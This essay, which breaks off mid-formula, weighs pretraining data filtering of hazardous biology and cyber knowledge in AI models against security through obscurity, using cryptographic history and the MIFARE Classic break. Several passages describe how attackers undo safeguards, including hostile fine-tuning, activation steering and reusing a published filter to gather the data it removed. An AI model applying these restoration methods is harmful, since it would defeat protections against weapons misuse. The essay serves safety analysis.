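# Safety through ignorance compared with security through obscurity

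## Filtering hazardous text out of training data, and the charge against it

Pretraining data filtering removes text about a chosen subject, usually a hazard such as biological weapons, from the data on which a developer first trains an AI model. The aim is a finished model that lacks the knowledge altogether, so that nobody can extract it by trickery or tampering. Relying on this gap in knowledge to prevent harm is *safety through ignorance*. Critics liken it to *security through obscurity*, relying on attackers not knowing how a system works, which security engineers generally distrust. Whether the comparison holds depends on how a language model acquires its knowledge, what the other safeguards do, and exactly what a filter removes.

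### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the developer runs hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next token. Predicting the next word of a virology paper requires some knowledge of virology, and models learn most of their facts at this stage. Saying that a model "knows" a fact means that it answers questions about the fact correctly without the answer being in the prompt.

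Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on many dangerous requests, each paired with a reply that declines, until it usually declines such requests.

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let the public use the model through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, users can then switch off any screening software that comes with the model, and nobody can monitor misuse centrally or recall the copies. OpenAI, for example, restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered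 users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot recall downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

### Cannot and will not

Refusal training is a *dispositional safeguard*, which makes a model decline to give help that it could give. Classifiers that screen requests and answers, or staff who monitor accounts, are *deployment safeguards*, which are controls outside the model. Both leave dangerous knowledge in the model's weights, while filtering the training data is meant to keep it out. *Deep Ignorance*, an article from EleutherAI, a research group that trains and publishes open models, uses bombs as an example. A model that doesn't know how to build one is unlikely to be much use to a bomber, even if it never refuses a question about bombs.

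The distinction matters most for open weights, because fine-tuning can quickly undo refusal training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Jain and colleagues to explain why. Fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities without removing them, so a little more fine-tuning brings them back. The paper reports that a few hundred steps (single updates of the weights) or fewer had consistently been enough to undo existing safeguards, including some designed to resist tampering.

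Filtering does not suit every kind of bad behavior. Two other research teams filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of training data and then gave their models safety training, but the models sometimes resisted certain attacks less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on whether the behavior requires precise information. Being abusive, or trying to comply with a harmful request, does not, and a model can pick up the tendency from almost anywhere in the data. A fact about how a virus spreads between mammals is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, so a developer might be able to find them all. This is a conjecture fitted to a few results, but it explains why work on filtering has concentrated on technical subjects.

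### How one filter works

In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, O'Brien and colleagues used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for hazardous material and filtered out text about them. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice test on virology, genetics and laboratory technique, with questions that are close to weapons knowledge but not dangerous themselves. The test's makers also distribute 24,453 scientific documents on the same subjects, which gave the team a sample of what it wanted to remove.

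The pipeline begins with a blocklist of about 6,000 characteristic terms that a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted from those documents. A program then searched every training document, more than 400 million in total, for these terms. Documents with fewer than two listed terms stayed in without further review, and 91.58% of the pretraining documents passed this way. The search is plain string matching, which takes little compute but is crude. For example, "pathogen" is on the list, so a harmless article on tomato blight that uses the word is flagged if it also contains one other listed term.

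Flagged documents can then go to a classifier. The team fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents to tell the target material from ordinary biology and general text. The classifier estimates the probability that each flagged document is unsafe, and the filter removes those above a set threshold. Because only about one document in twelve reached this stage, it used an estimated 0.83% of the computing used to train the main model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end Nvidia processors.

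A developer who wants a stricter filter can skip the classifier and discard everything the blocklist flags. The team did this for most of its data, so the paper's usually quoted figure of 8.42% of pretraining documents removed reflects the blocklist alone. It used the classifier to choose removals only in the last part of training, and only for one of the two main filtered models.

Every model in the set has 6.9 billion parameters, and the team trained each from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion, used in a final phase called annealing, included a larger share of instructional and specialist material.

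| Model | Removed from pretraining documents | Removed from annealing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Nothing |
| Weak filter | 8.42% (blocklist only) | 4.96% (blocklist, then classifier) |
| Strong filter | 8.42% (blocklist only) | 9.36% (blocklist only) |

For the weak filter, the team filled the gap in the annealing data with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant. All three models had the same architecture, training settings and total number of training tokens, so any difference in their knowledge comes from the data. The team also released versions of the baseline and of filtered models with *circuit breaking*, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous content. This let them compare the two defenses and test whether combining them gives more protection.

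The filtered models scored near chance on the harder form of the WMDP-Bio questions, with no notable loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense. They also withstood a much larger amount of hostile fine-tuning than models protected by circuit breaking. However, they could still use the biology missing from their training data when someone put it in the prompt.

These are small models, and the team did not train them to compete. It stopped when the baseline reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%, and spent the rest of its budget on filtering experiments. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many. Some evidence suggests that size itself is not an obstacle to filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports experiments that removed individual tokens, whereas O'Brien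 and colleagues removed whole documents. Across models that spanned a hundredfold range of training compute, filtering became more effective as compute grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model did about as well on the unwanted subject as an unfiltered one trained with about a seven-thousandth of the compute. But that model is even smaller than those of O'Brien and colleagues, and applying the result to models with trillions of parameters is an extrapolation.

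### Who filters

Several developers report some filtering, but few explain it. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models, all released between January and October 2025. The documentation for six mentioned curating training data for safety. The discussion ran to one to three sentences for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, a paragraph for OpenAI's gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4, and a separate section for IBM's Granite 3.3. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1 and three other families didn't mention it, though their developers may have filtered without reporting it. The count of six overstates how many reported filtering pretraining data, because some of those passages concern later stages of training.

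Anthropic, which keeps its models' weights closed, described an experiment in 2025 in which it used a classifier to find and remove harmful information from pretraining data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. It filtered the data before training because removing knowledge afterwards tends either to leave some behind or to damage other abilities. The company reported that filtering out certain data could reduce a model's harmful knowledge without otherwise degrading its capabilities.

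The most prominent recent case concerns hacking. In *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters in October that Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding material. The company published the weights within two weeks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company removed security data from two later stages: mid-training, which corresponds roughly to annealing, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. K3.1 Pro therefore kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original pretraining, so it is not a filtered model in the sense of the *Deep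 Ignorance* experiments.

### The charge

Security engineers usually argue against obscurity from Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a changeable key is public. No author appears to have assessed filtering against the full principle. The charge here combines arguments from the security literature with published criticisms of filtering. The most pointed criticisms come from a LessWrong forum post by O'Brien (2026), lead author of *Deep Ignorance*. The charge is that filtering's protection is brittle, gives false assurance, and displaces other safeguards.

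The first part of the charge is that filtering is brittle. A hidden design protects a system only until somebody works it out, and on this view a filtered model is safe only until somebody supplies what it lacks. O'Brien names two ways to do so, fine-tuning the model on relevant data and putting the data into the prompt. He expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time and then fail as models become more capable. A reader of his original 2025 announcement had raised another route. If someone asked for a compact device that releases a lot of energy very fast, without using the word "bomb", a model with good general physics and chemistry might reconstruct the missing knowledge. The reader argued that the model would do this with the same reasoning that makes it useful elsewhere, so a developer could not remove that ability without losing the usefulness. With open weights, one success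 can serve many people, and Casper and colleagues note that users already share thousands of models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. How much the objection weighs depends on the *restoration cost*, meaning the data, computing and skill that an attacker needs to put the capability back, although even great difficulty would not make restoration impossible.

The complaint about false assurance concerns developers and the public. O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and he regrets that his own paper painted "a too rosy picture" of it. His example is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained with the security data left in, using an internal test of writing working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Maier reports that the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts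 and the released model solved 81.0%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but the released model still succeeds four times out of five and does better than its predecessor, K3. A reader who saw only the Reuters headline about curbed hacking ability would probably expect a larger drop.

One person who replied to O'Brien questioned the complaint, asking which companies were doing this, having seen little from open-weight developers about filtering. The question is fair, since Moonshot said only that it aimed not to release open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Baptista quotes no claim that the model is safe from misuse. *Deep Ignorance* also recommended filtering as one layer among several. How little developers disclose is better support for this part of the charge. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that companies that reported filtering did not describe their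 methods, how much data they removed, or the measured effect on what the model could do. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell a thorough filter from a token one, and the two can differ a great deal. Casper and colleagues cite research that found the filtering of gpt-oss ineffective, in contrast to the successes with smaller models.

Displacement occurs when developers who filter training data neglect other safeguards. Refusal training and monitoring cost money and irritate legitimate users, so a developer who believes that a model contains no dangerous knowledge has a reason to do less of both. Taking less care because one believes that another protection is in place is called *risk compensation*. O'Brien has a similar worry about research budgets. He thinks open-weight developers have barely begun to invest in filtering, the simplest measure available, and have neglected the harder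 science of building models that resist both learning a hazardous subject and reasoning about it from a prompt.

Filtering could also unintentionally weaken refusals. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* discusses the concern that a model may need to know something about a hazard to recognize and refuse requests about it. The evidence comes from work on toxic language, where models trained on less toxic text produced less of it but were harder to align on toxic queries. If O'Brien and colleagues' conjecture about tendencies and precise facts is right, the effect may be weaker for technical hazards. Their own models cannot settle this because they had no instruction training.

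## Why security engineers distrust obscurity, and when they accept it

The distrust is older than computers. In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*, an article on the French army's ciphers. A cipher is a method of scrambling messages, and its key is the word or number that sets up the method for one group of correspondents. The article set six requirements for a cipher that an army could rely on for years. One is that the system must not require secrecy and can fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble. Another is that the correspondents can remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. Engineers today combine these two requirements as Kerckhoffs's principle.

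*(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe's introduction to an English reprint of Kerckhoffs's article, points out that the clause about replacing the key gets much less attention than the one about secrecy. The key matters because a system with a public design and no key protects nothing.

Kerckhoffs had a practical reason for his rule. He used "secret" to mean the material part of a system, such as its tables, codebooks and machines. If many officers carry these, any engagement involving one of them can expose the system, even if nobody turns traitor. He thought this was reason enough to condemn the codebook the army was then using. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighboring countries could copy.

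Kerckhoffs required the cipher to be unbreakable in practice, "if not mathematically". He thought the ability to change keys was essential, but not enough on its own. Some officers argued that battlefield orders need to stay secret for only three or four hours, and that an army can always change its key. Kerckhoffs replied that a message from a besieged city may stay sensitive for much longer, and that whoever works out a key can immediately read every later message that uses it. He also warned that an army should not count on being able to change keys during a long campaign.

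The American mathematician Claude Shannon built the same idea into the theory of codes. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) assumes that the enemy knows the system and lacks only the key, an assumption now known as Shannon's maxim. Shannon considered the objection that real codebreakers often don't know which system they face. One of his two answers was to count the choice of system as part of the key. If an eavesdropper can't tell which of three ciphers a message uses, and each cipher has the same number of keys, the eavesdropper has three times as many possibilities to search. Making the key two binary digits longer would multiply the possibilities by four, so it would add more protection than hiding the choice of cipher.

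Shannon's other answer was that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since a designer must expect somebody to discover the system eventually. He also described the extreme case of a system with only one possible key, which gives no secrecy because anyone who knows the method has everything the intended reader has.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the rule from ciphers to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of open design holds that protection should not depend on "the ignorance of potential attackers" but on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard. They added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. They were writing about the attacker's ignorance, but a filtered model lacks the knowledge too, and defenders of filtering base much of their case on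 that difference.

### How secret designs fail

A secret design is the same in every copy, so attackers have to discover it only once. Suppose the discovery costs D, and each attack that uses it costs a further x. Attackers who share what they learn and attack N targets pay an average of

D/N + x

for each target. As N grows, D/N shrinks toward zero and only x remains. A separate key for each target does not get cheaper in this way. If finding one key costs k, the average becomes D/N + x + k, and the attackers pay k every time. The table uses invented figures: $50,000 to discover the design, $5 to carry out each attack and $1,000 to find each key.

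| Targets attacked | Average cost, secret design only | Average cost, secret design and separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,005 | $51,005 |
| 100 | $505 | $1,505 |
| 10,000 | $10 | $1,010 |
| 1,000,000 | $5.05 | $1,005.05 |

The secret design contributes fifty times as much protection as the key when there is a single target, but only five cents per target when there are a million. This makes secrecy a poor defense against ticket fraud, but it may be a better one against a crime that someone needs to commit only once, provided that the criminal has to pay D personally. Often somebody else has already paid it, such as a university laboratory that publishes its results. D also falls as tools improve. *Shai-Hulud's Source Code Leaked*, a 2026 issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, announced the end of "opaque defense", arguing that AI makes it easy to understand how defensive tools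 work.

The owner of a secret design usually cannot change it after it leaks. Replacing a stolen password takes a minute, but replacing a design means engineering a new one and swapping out every copy in use. If the owner could introduce a new design after every M attacks, and each design cost D to discover, the attackers' average cost per attack would stay at D/M + x. When the design is built into hardware, or into software on other people's machines, attackers can make M as large as they like.

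Secrecy also keeps out people who might have found the flaws early. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that when only the keys are secret, many reviewers can examine a mechanism without weakening it, and a skeptical buyer can check that it is good enough. Kerckhoffs similarly wanted officers to study codebreaking, because he thought only people who knew how ciphers fail would stop making the blunders that reveal keys. When the design is secret, the outsiders most likely to study it are those with something to gain from breaking it, and they have little reason to report what they find.

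Without outside criticism, owners tend to overrate their own systems. Kerckhoffs told a story about an enciphered dispatch that reached the French war ministry on a Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war. The head of the cipher office was away and the minister did not know the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try to read it without one. The son had the text a few hours later. Kerckhoffs was amazed that professors still recommended wartime ciphers that an experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He blamed exaggerated claims by some writers and a lack of serious work on codebreaking.

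### The secret cipher of the MIFARE Classic

The MIFARE Classic card shows all four weaknesses in one product. Philips Semiconductors, later NXP, introduced this contactless smart card in 1994, and it spread to office doors and public transport around the world. By NXP's own figure, reported in Electronic Payments International, it had 70 percent of the global market. The card and the reader used a shared key to prove to each other that they were genuine and then encrypted their exchange, both with CRYPTO1, a cipher that the company kept secret. The company advertised "advanced security levels", but the key was only 48 bits long, which *Secret Algorithms in Hardware* (Nohl, 2008) considered mediocre at best.

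The cipher existed only as circuits on the chip, with no known software version to take apart. Nohl, Evans and colleagues, in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, note that most people thought it too expensive to reconstruct a design from hardware alone. The team found a cheap way. They dissolved cards in acetone and fuming nitric acid to free the chips, polished the chips down, and photographed them through a simple optical microscope. The polishing could be done with sandpaper on a kitchen table, according to Nohl's slides. A chip has several thousand logic gates (its basic circuits) but only about 70 different types, so software could identify them in the photographs, according to slides from the first talk, published by the German hackers' association CCC (2007). The team then checked its reconstruction against recorded exchanges between cards and readers.

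Karsten Nohl and his colleagues announced their results in Germany on 28 December 2007. The following month, UVA Security Research Group's *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008) reported that London's Oyster travel cards used the chip and that the Dutch government was reconsidering its planned use of the chip in a national transport card.

Once the cipher was known, breaking a key took little time. A 48-bit key has about 281 trillion possible values. Nohl (2008) estimated that a $100,000 cluster of programmable chips could try them all in 50 minutes. An algebraic attack, which exploits the structure of the cipher, took 30 seconds on an ordinary PC.

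Meanwhile, a group at Radboud University in the Netherlands had reconstructed the cipher without cutting up any chips, by studying how cards and readers behave. In March 2008 it announced a serious flaw. Its best attack needed one or two login attempts at a genuine reader and less than a second of computing on ordinary hardware. Radboud's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* describes a demonstration on the locks of the university's own building.

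NXP went to court to stop the group from publishing. The hearing was on 10 July (UVA Security Research Group, *NXP Lawsuit*, 2008), and the judge refused the request on 18 July. According to Radboud University (2008), the court in Arnhem held that freedom of expression covered the article and that a democratic society has a strong interest in publishing scientific results. The paper appeared that October.

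The cards stayed in use for years. *Wirelessly Pickpocketing a Mifare Classic Card*, by Garcia, van Rossum and colleagues, soon presented attacks that needed only the card, not a genuine reader. Manufacturers released hardened versions, but *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (Meijer and Verdult, 2015) presented an attack that broke those too, when the Classic was still the most widely deployed contactless smart card in the world. The attack recovered a key in about five minutes on one laptop core. Blocking it would have meant upgrading cards and readers to a new, incompatible protocol. In 2020 a Chinese manufacturer released a Classic-compatible chip meant to resist every known card-only attack. The security company Quarkslab later defeated that chip and found a hidden backdoor in its hardware.

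Besides its secret cipher, the MIFARE Classic had a 48-bit key, short enough for an attacker to find by trying every key even if the cipher had been published. The secret appeared to last thirteen years, from the card's launch to the Berlin announcement. That is a long time, but a thief who worked out the cipher in 2000 would have had no reason to tell anyone. Nohl concluded that obscurity adds security only in the short run and that the lack of peer review hurts later. His second point fits the record well, since Meijer and Verdult note that many serious weaknesses came to light once researchers knew the cipher, by which time the cards were widely used.

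### When hiding something helps

Kerckhoffs's principle requires the designer to assume that the enemy has the design, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it. Governments keep some of their ciphers secret, and those ciphers may well be strong enough to publish.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier extended the principle from ciphers to security systems in general in a 2002 interview with *The Atlantic*. He argued that every secret is a point where a system can fail, and called secrecy "a prime cause of brittleness". A brittle system fails suddenly and completely, rather than losing only some of its strength. Since every real system depends on some secrets, if only passwords, the practical advice is to have few of them and to choose ones that are easy to replace.

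In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official, asked why soldiers hide their defenses while programmers publish theirs. He used the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it is much less useful against the second, who may have seen the first one fall or read about it on the internet. Firewalls, packaged software and encryption are like a pit that thousands of people can inspect every day with almost no effort, recording what they find.

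Two changes to the example make hiding useful again. The owner can fill in old pits and dig new ones at unpredictable times, so that what attackers learned earlier no longer helps them. Or the owner can use a hidden camera. A burglar who falls into a pit learns where it is, but a burglar can pass a camera many times without learning that it is there. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004) describes how Swire later introduced a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. When L is low, as with surveillance, secrecy helps the defender a great deal.

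Swire's 2004 article turned these ideas into a general model. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the model distinguishes four cases by how much disclosure would help attackers, by showing them a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it would help defenders, by showing them what to fix.

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
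|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

An army knows who its own people are and can order them to improve a defense, so it gains little from public disclosure. The maker of a mass-market program has thousands of unknown customers and can't warn them without also warning attackers, so disclosure is more useful there. The MIFARE Classic seems to belong under information sharing, because criminals learned a method from the publication, but transport authorities and building managers also learned that they needed better cards.

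Dave Aitel, a professional hacker, thought Swire had underestimated how easily attackers can practice. Aitel (2004) argued on a security mailing list that an attacker who has one copy of a program can run it as many times as necessary, so the program gains nothing by freezing when attacked. Swire answered that some software runs only on another person's machine, where an attacker may not get continuous access. Each was right about a different situation, and much the same difference separates a model that anyone can download from one that stays on its developer's servers.

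*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws that became fully public with flaws that their discoverers disclosed in a more limited way, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. According to a summary on an LSE blog, however, the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. This was probably because defenders installed countermeasures sooner. These results concern flaws that somebody could fix, so they are a poor guide to a product like the MIFARE Classic, where the fix was to buy new cards and readers.

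Owners may also keep information secret for reasons unrelated to safety. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarizes a later article in which Swire treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely independent. A company may hide a design because it is valuable to rivals, even if publishing it would make the product safer. A company's secrecy is therefore weak evidence that the secrecy protects anybody.

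Official guidance accepts concealment as an extra safeguard. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Guide to General Server Security* (2008), advises that a system's security should not depend on keeping its implementation or components secret. MITRE, a research organization that maintains a catalogue of common software and hardware weaknesses, has listed reliance on obscurity among them since 2008. According to the entry, obscurity can be a small part of *defense in depth*, the use of several safeguards so that the failure of one does not cause harm by itself, because it makes more work for an attacker, but it is a significant risk when it is the main protection. The US Department of Homeland Security has also sponsored research on "moving target defense", which applies Swire's trick of moving the pits to software by repeatedly changing a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes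 out of date.

### Four tests for a safeguard

The arguments for and against obscurity suggest four questions to ask about any safeguard that relies on something attackers do not have.

One test of a design is whether its protection survives full disclosure. Engineers assume that the attacker has the design documents, the source code and a working copy, then work out what the attacker still lacks and how much effort it would take to get. With a well-designed cipher, the attacker still lacks the key, and finding it by trial would take far longer than anyone can wait. With the MIFARE Classic, the attacker also lacked the key but could find it in under a second. The test therefore measures effort, and labelling a design "open" or "secret" is not enough to determine the result. For a filtered model, the equivalent measure is how much effort someone who knows exactly what the filter removed would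 need to restore it.

*Can the owner renew it?* A protection passes if the owner can replace what leaked faster and with fewer resources than attackers can discover the replacement. Kerckhoffs's warning about long campaigns applies here, because a key that officers could change but don't is little better than a fixed one.

*Can outsiders check it?* Outsiders need enough access to find a weakness before attackers exploit it, and the freedom to publish what they find. The Radboud group had access because anyone could buy the cards, but it had to win in court before it could publish. An owner's assurance that its staff have tested the product does not count, because the staff may share its blind spots.

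Security engineers are more willing to accept obscurity when another defense backs it up. A transport company can detect and block a forged card by comparing each card's balance with its central records, but a door lock that checks only the card will open for a forged one.

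## What an attacker who knows everything about the filter still lacks

O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and models and explained how they built the blocklist and trained the classifier. They withheld the documents that the filter removed. An attacker therefore starts with most of what Kerckhoffs's principle assumes an enemy will get, but very little of it helps restore the biology knowledge missing from the models.

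The blocklist names terms without explaining them, so a reader learns which techniques worried the team but not how to perform them. The classifier only recognizes hazardous papers and cannot generate text. The list of removed subjects was public before the experiment began, since WMDP-Bio had already named its six topics, which include dual-use virology and bioterrorism.

The weights look more promising to an attacker, who can use them to change the model's internal activity as well as ask it questions. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a change to this activity that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it during the real test. It worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but failed when the model had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. The team suspects that the attack brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests rather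 than knowledge of biology.

Training on the withheld data restores the capability. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained some of these models without any viral proteins and measured how closely each model's ranking of mutations by their effects matched the ranking found in the laboratory. Further training on the removed sequences brought the filtered models' average score back to the level of unfiltered ones.

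The team also tried training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. This raised the largest filtered model's score on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214 and closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. On a second set of viral measurements, the allowed data closed only 33% of the gap. Related knowledge can therefore partly replace the withheld data, at least in proteins.

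The filter's rules are useful to an attacker in one way, because a program that finds hazardous documents to discard can also be used to collect them. O'Brien and colleagues took their pretraining text from DCLM, a public collection of web pages, so somebody else could run the published code over the same pages and save the documents it rejects. The rules don't restore the capability themselves, but they make it easier to collect the data that does.

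### Suppressed, absent and undisclosed knowledge

The comparison with obscurity fits best when a model has dangerous knowledge and later training suppresses it. Refusal training does this, and so does *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove a subject from a finished model. An attacker who downloads such a model already has everything needed to recover that knowledge, much as anyone with a MIFARE Classic card had the secret cipher in the card's chip.

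Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, showed that fine-tuning can suppress an ability by adding a small correction, or "wrapper", while leaving the ability itself in place. They trained a small model to count the letters a, b and c in artificial strings, then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, there was always one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one. After this training, the model did badly when asked to count a's, but the researchers could still read the number of a's from its internal signals. When the fine-tuning had been gentle, deleting between 5 and 15 neurons (the model's basic computing units) restored the old ability.

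They then repeated the exercise with models that write short children's stories. The team fine-tuned some models to suppress the plot twists they had learned to write in pretraining. A comparison model never saw a twist in pretraining. The team then trained all of them to write twists and counted how many of their stories contained one. The table shows the results for the most thorough of three suppression methods, run at two learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

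| Model | Before training | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, one learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, other learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Twists never learned | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Before the extra training, all three models behaved alike, so nobody could have told suppression from ignorance by reading their stories. The difference appeared within a few hundred steps and disappeared by step 3,000, by which time the ignorant model had also learned to write twists. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the team judged only about sixteen stories per model at each point. A second measure, how well the models predicted stories with twists, supports the same conclusion. The suppressed models improved rapidly within 30 to 300 steps, and the comparison models never caught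 up.

These are toy models, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, still gives the wrapper account as a reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of models in the first place.

An attacker can recover suppressed knowledge by fine-tuning a model on almost any text, but has to get absent knowledge from another source. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with an attack that used no biology, fine-tuning their models on a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles called WikiText. The models that relied on circuit breaking soon began to answer the biology questions again, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

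Removing documents from the training data does not guarantee that a model lacks the knowledge in them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents, and that early language models sometimes picked up knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models pieced together general facts from hints scattered across many documents, and consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities could arise from approved data in this way. A filtered model may therefore have some of the knowledge in a weak form, which fine-tuning could strengthen with less data than a model with none of it would need.

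A developer can also keep a filter's details secret, which is literal obscurity. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering without giving precise details.

Keeping the filter's rules secret probably protects very little. An outsider who knew the rules might look for gaps, such as a language the blocklist doesn't cover, but anyone who has the weights can find those gaps by testing the model. The secrecy mainly keeps customers and regulators from judging the filter.

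The case for withholding particular terms is stronger, because a list of what experts fear can suggest threats that people hadn't considered. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) notes that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own biological program. A developer could withhold the most sensitive terms and still publish its method, the amount of data removed and its test results.

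### Is the withheld data a key?

A fully informed attacker still needs the withheld data, much as they would need a cryptographic key. But a key is a random number that works on only one system, so nobody else has a reason to publish it, while the withheld data consists of facts that other people find useful. Maiwald and colleagues point out that most of the relevant protein data is already in the public domain, and the biology papers behind WMDP-Bio came from PubMed, a public index of medical research.

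A good key also opens only one lock. Withheld data lacks this property because the facts of virology are the same for everyone. A dataset that restores one filtered model should work on any other model that lacks the same subject, including models from other companies. In this respect withheld data is worse than the secret cipher of the MIFARE Classic, which worked for only one family of products. Attackers who share the dataset need to assemble it only once, just as they need to uncover a secret design only once. After somebody uploads a restored model, others can download it without repeating the work.

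A developer cannot replace the withheld data after a leak as it could a leaked password, because the facts about how a virus spreads do not change. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can at least withdraw the model and train another with a stricter filter. It cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works more like a real key. It adds extra modules to the network during pretraining and steers what the model learns about a sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics, into one of them. A developer can then give trusted users the complete model and everyone else a version without that module. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, a model with the module removed performed much like one trained on filtered data.

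The developer can keep such a module secret, but if it leaked once, it would work with every copy of the model. An attacker without the module could still fine-tune the public version on ordinary virology texts. Roland and colleagues report that their models resist this fine-tuning better than models treated with unlearning.

For models that stay on a developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving the sensitive knowledge out of the weights and putting it in a database that the filtered model could consult only when serving trusted users. Access to the database works like a good key, because the developer can grant it to one person and revoke it without retraining the model. This would not work with open weights, since users could connect the model to their own database.

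### What restoration costs

A 48-bit key takes up six bytes, and a thief who has it can use it immediately. Withheld data takes more work, which is why the comparison with obscurity cannot settle how secure a filtered model is. The useful measure is

restoration cost = data + computing + skill

where data means finding, selecting and preparing the material, computing means the processor time for fine-tuning, and skill means the expertise to do both. Each can be the main obstacle.

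O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the attacker's bottleneck. WMDP's makers reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and test questions, and O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. This estimate is rough because the $200,000 includes writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the makers now share the finished collection of biology papers with people who register for it. Truly hazardous material, however, might be harder to assemble than this harmless stand-in. Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, later wrote that it was unclear whether obtaining data would be a meaningful bottleneck.

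Lewis and colleagues describe *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that scientists pass on in the laboratory and seldom publish, as a possible barrier to misuse. An unfiltered model wouldn't have learned unwritten know-how from text either, so this barrier exists with or without filtering and does not belong in the restoration cost.

The computing required for training is roughly

C = 6 × P × D

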